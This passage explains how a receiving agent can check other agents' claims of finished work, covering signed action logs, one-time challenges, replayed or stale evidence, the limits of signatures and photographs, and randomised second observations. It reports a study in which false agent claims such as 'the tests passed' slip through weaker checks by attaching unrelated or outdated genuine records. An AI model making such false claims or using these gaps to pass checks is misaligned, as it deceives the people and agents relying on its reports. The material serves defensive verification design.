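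*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a third design, for messages between agents. A separate signer, which the agent can't control, keeps a log of the agent's actions. When the agent claims that "the tests passed", it has to attach the signer's record. The record counts as proof only if something other than the agent ran the tests and reported the result. Ghosh tried this on 712 false claims and 83 honest messages and compared it with weaker checks.

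| What the receiving agent checks | False claims accepted, of 712 | Honest messages accepted, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 | 83 |
| Only the signature on the message | 643 | 83 |
| That the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 | 83 |
| That independent records support the exact claim | 10 | 69 |

A log alone stopped fewer than a quarter of the false claims, because a sender could attach a genuine record of something else. The strictest check also marked 12 honest messages as unproven and rejected two. Ghosh designed the system, the test and the list of false claims, so 10 in 712 isn't an estimate of how often real attackers would succeed.

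### One-time challenges

A signature doesn't stop replays by itself, because an old receipt still has a valid signature. The usual remedy is a *one-time challenge*. The agent sends a new random number with its request, and the service must include that number in the signed reply. If an attacker replays an earlier reply, it contains the wrong number and the agent can reject it. The secret signal in a control system works in much the same way, except that the response comes from the physical process.

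Alternatively, the sender can put a unique number in each message, and the receiver can reject any number it has already received. The receiver must then store these numbers reliably. Ghosh modelled a scheme of this type, which caught 30 of 50 replays. Ten of the 20 it missed came after the receiver had restarted and lost its stored numbers.

A challenge shows only that the reply is new, because a service can attach the challenge's number to an old reading. All ten false claims that got past Ghosh's strictest check relied on real results that later events had made out of date, such as a program passing its tests before someone changed the code and it began to fail them. Ghosh suggests refusing evidence older than a set limit, or older than the last change the receiver knows about. For a file, the receiver can compare the contents directly.

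Neither signatures nor challenges help when an attacker blocks the reply, which leaves the agent where any other timeout would.

### Photographs and documents as proof of work

A valid signature shows who signed a report and that nobody has altered it since. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that it doesn't show that the report is true or includes every relevant fact. *CATP* (2026) adds that a receipt can't prove that the computer that issued it is honest. If the lamp at Three Mile Island had sent a signed signal, the signature would have been valid even though the valve was open.

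The same limit applies when an agent pays people based on photographs. A worker who has not cleaned the kitchen properly can leave the dirty corner out of the picture, send an old photograph, or generate one with AI. The agent can ask for the picture to include a slip of paper with that day's code. This rules out an unedited old photograph, but the worker can edit the code into one. Some cameras and programs can sign their images, and C2PA, a standard that *Actions with Receipts* (2026) lists among related work, attaches signed statements to media files. Such a signature can reveal later changes to the file, but a signing camera will also sign a photograph of a printed picture or of a different, clean kitchen. A plumber's signature on an invoice likewise shows who issued it but does not prove that the leak was repaired.

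A second observation helps more if the worker doesn't control it. Suppose workers falsely claim to have finished 10% of jobs, and a faked photograph passes inspection 90% of the time. A visiting neighbour would expose 90% of the undone jobs. Finished work always passes both checks.

| Evidence in favour of the claim | Chance that the job wasn't done |
|---|---|
| The worker's word | 10% |
| One photograph | 9.1% |
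| Three photographs, if a worker who can fake one can fake all three | 9.1% |
| One photograph and the neighbour's visit | 1.0% |
| The same, if one neighbour in five is helping the worker | 2.7% |

The agent should therefore choose the second observer itself, and the worker shouldn't know in advance who it will be.

Cheating also differs from ordinary failure because the worker can respond to the checks. Suppose faking a job saves $25 worth of effort, and a worker who gets caught loses the $40 fee and future jobs worth $60. Faking stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds 25%. If a visit to an undone job exposes it 90% of the time, the agent needs to send someone to about 28% of jobs, chosen at random. If the worker can predict which jobs will be visited, the visits deter cheating only on those jobs.

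This calculation assumes that the worker wants money. The attackers at Natanz wanted to cause damage, so the loss of future work would not have deterred them. When an attacker might gain from the failure and the harm would be serious, the agent needs the second observation every time before it takes an irreversible step.
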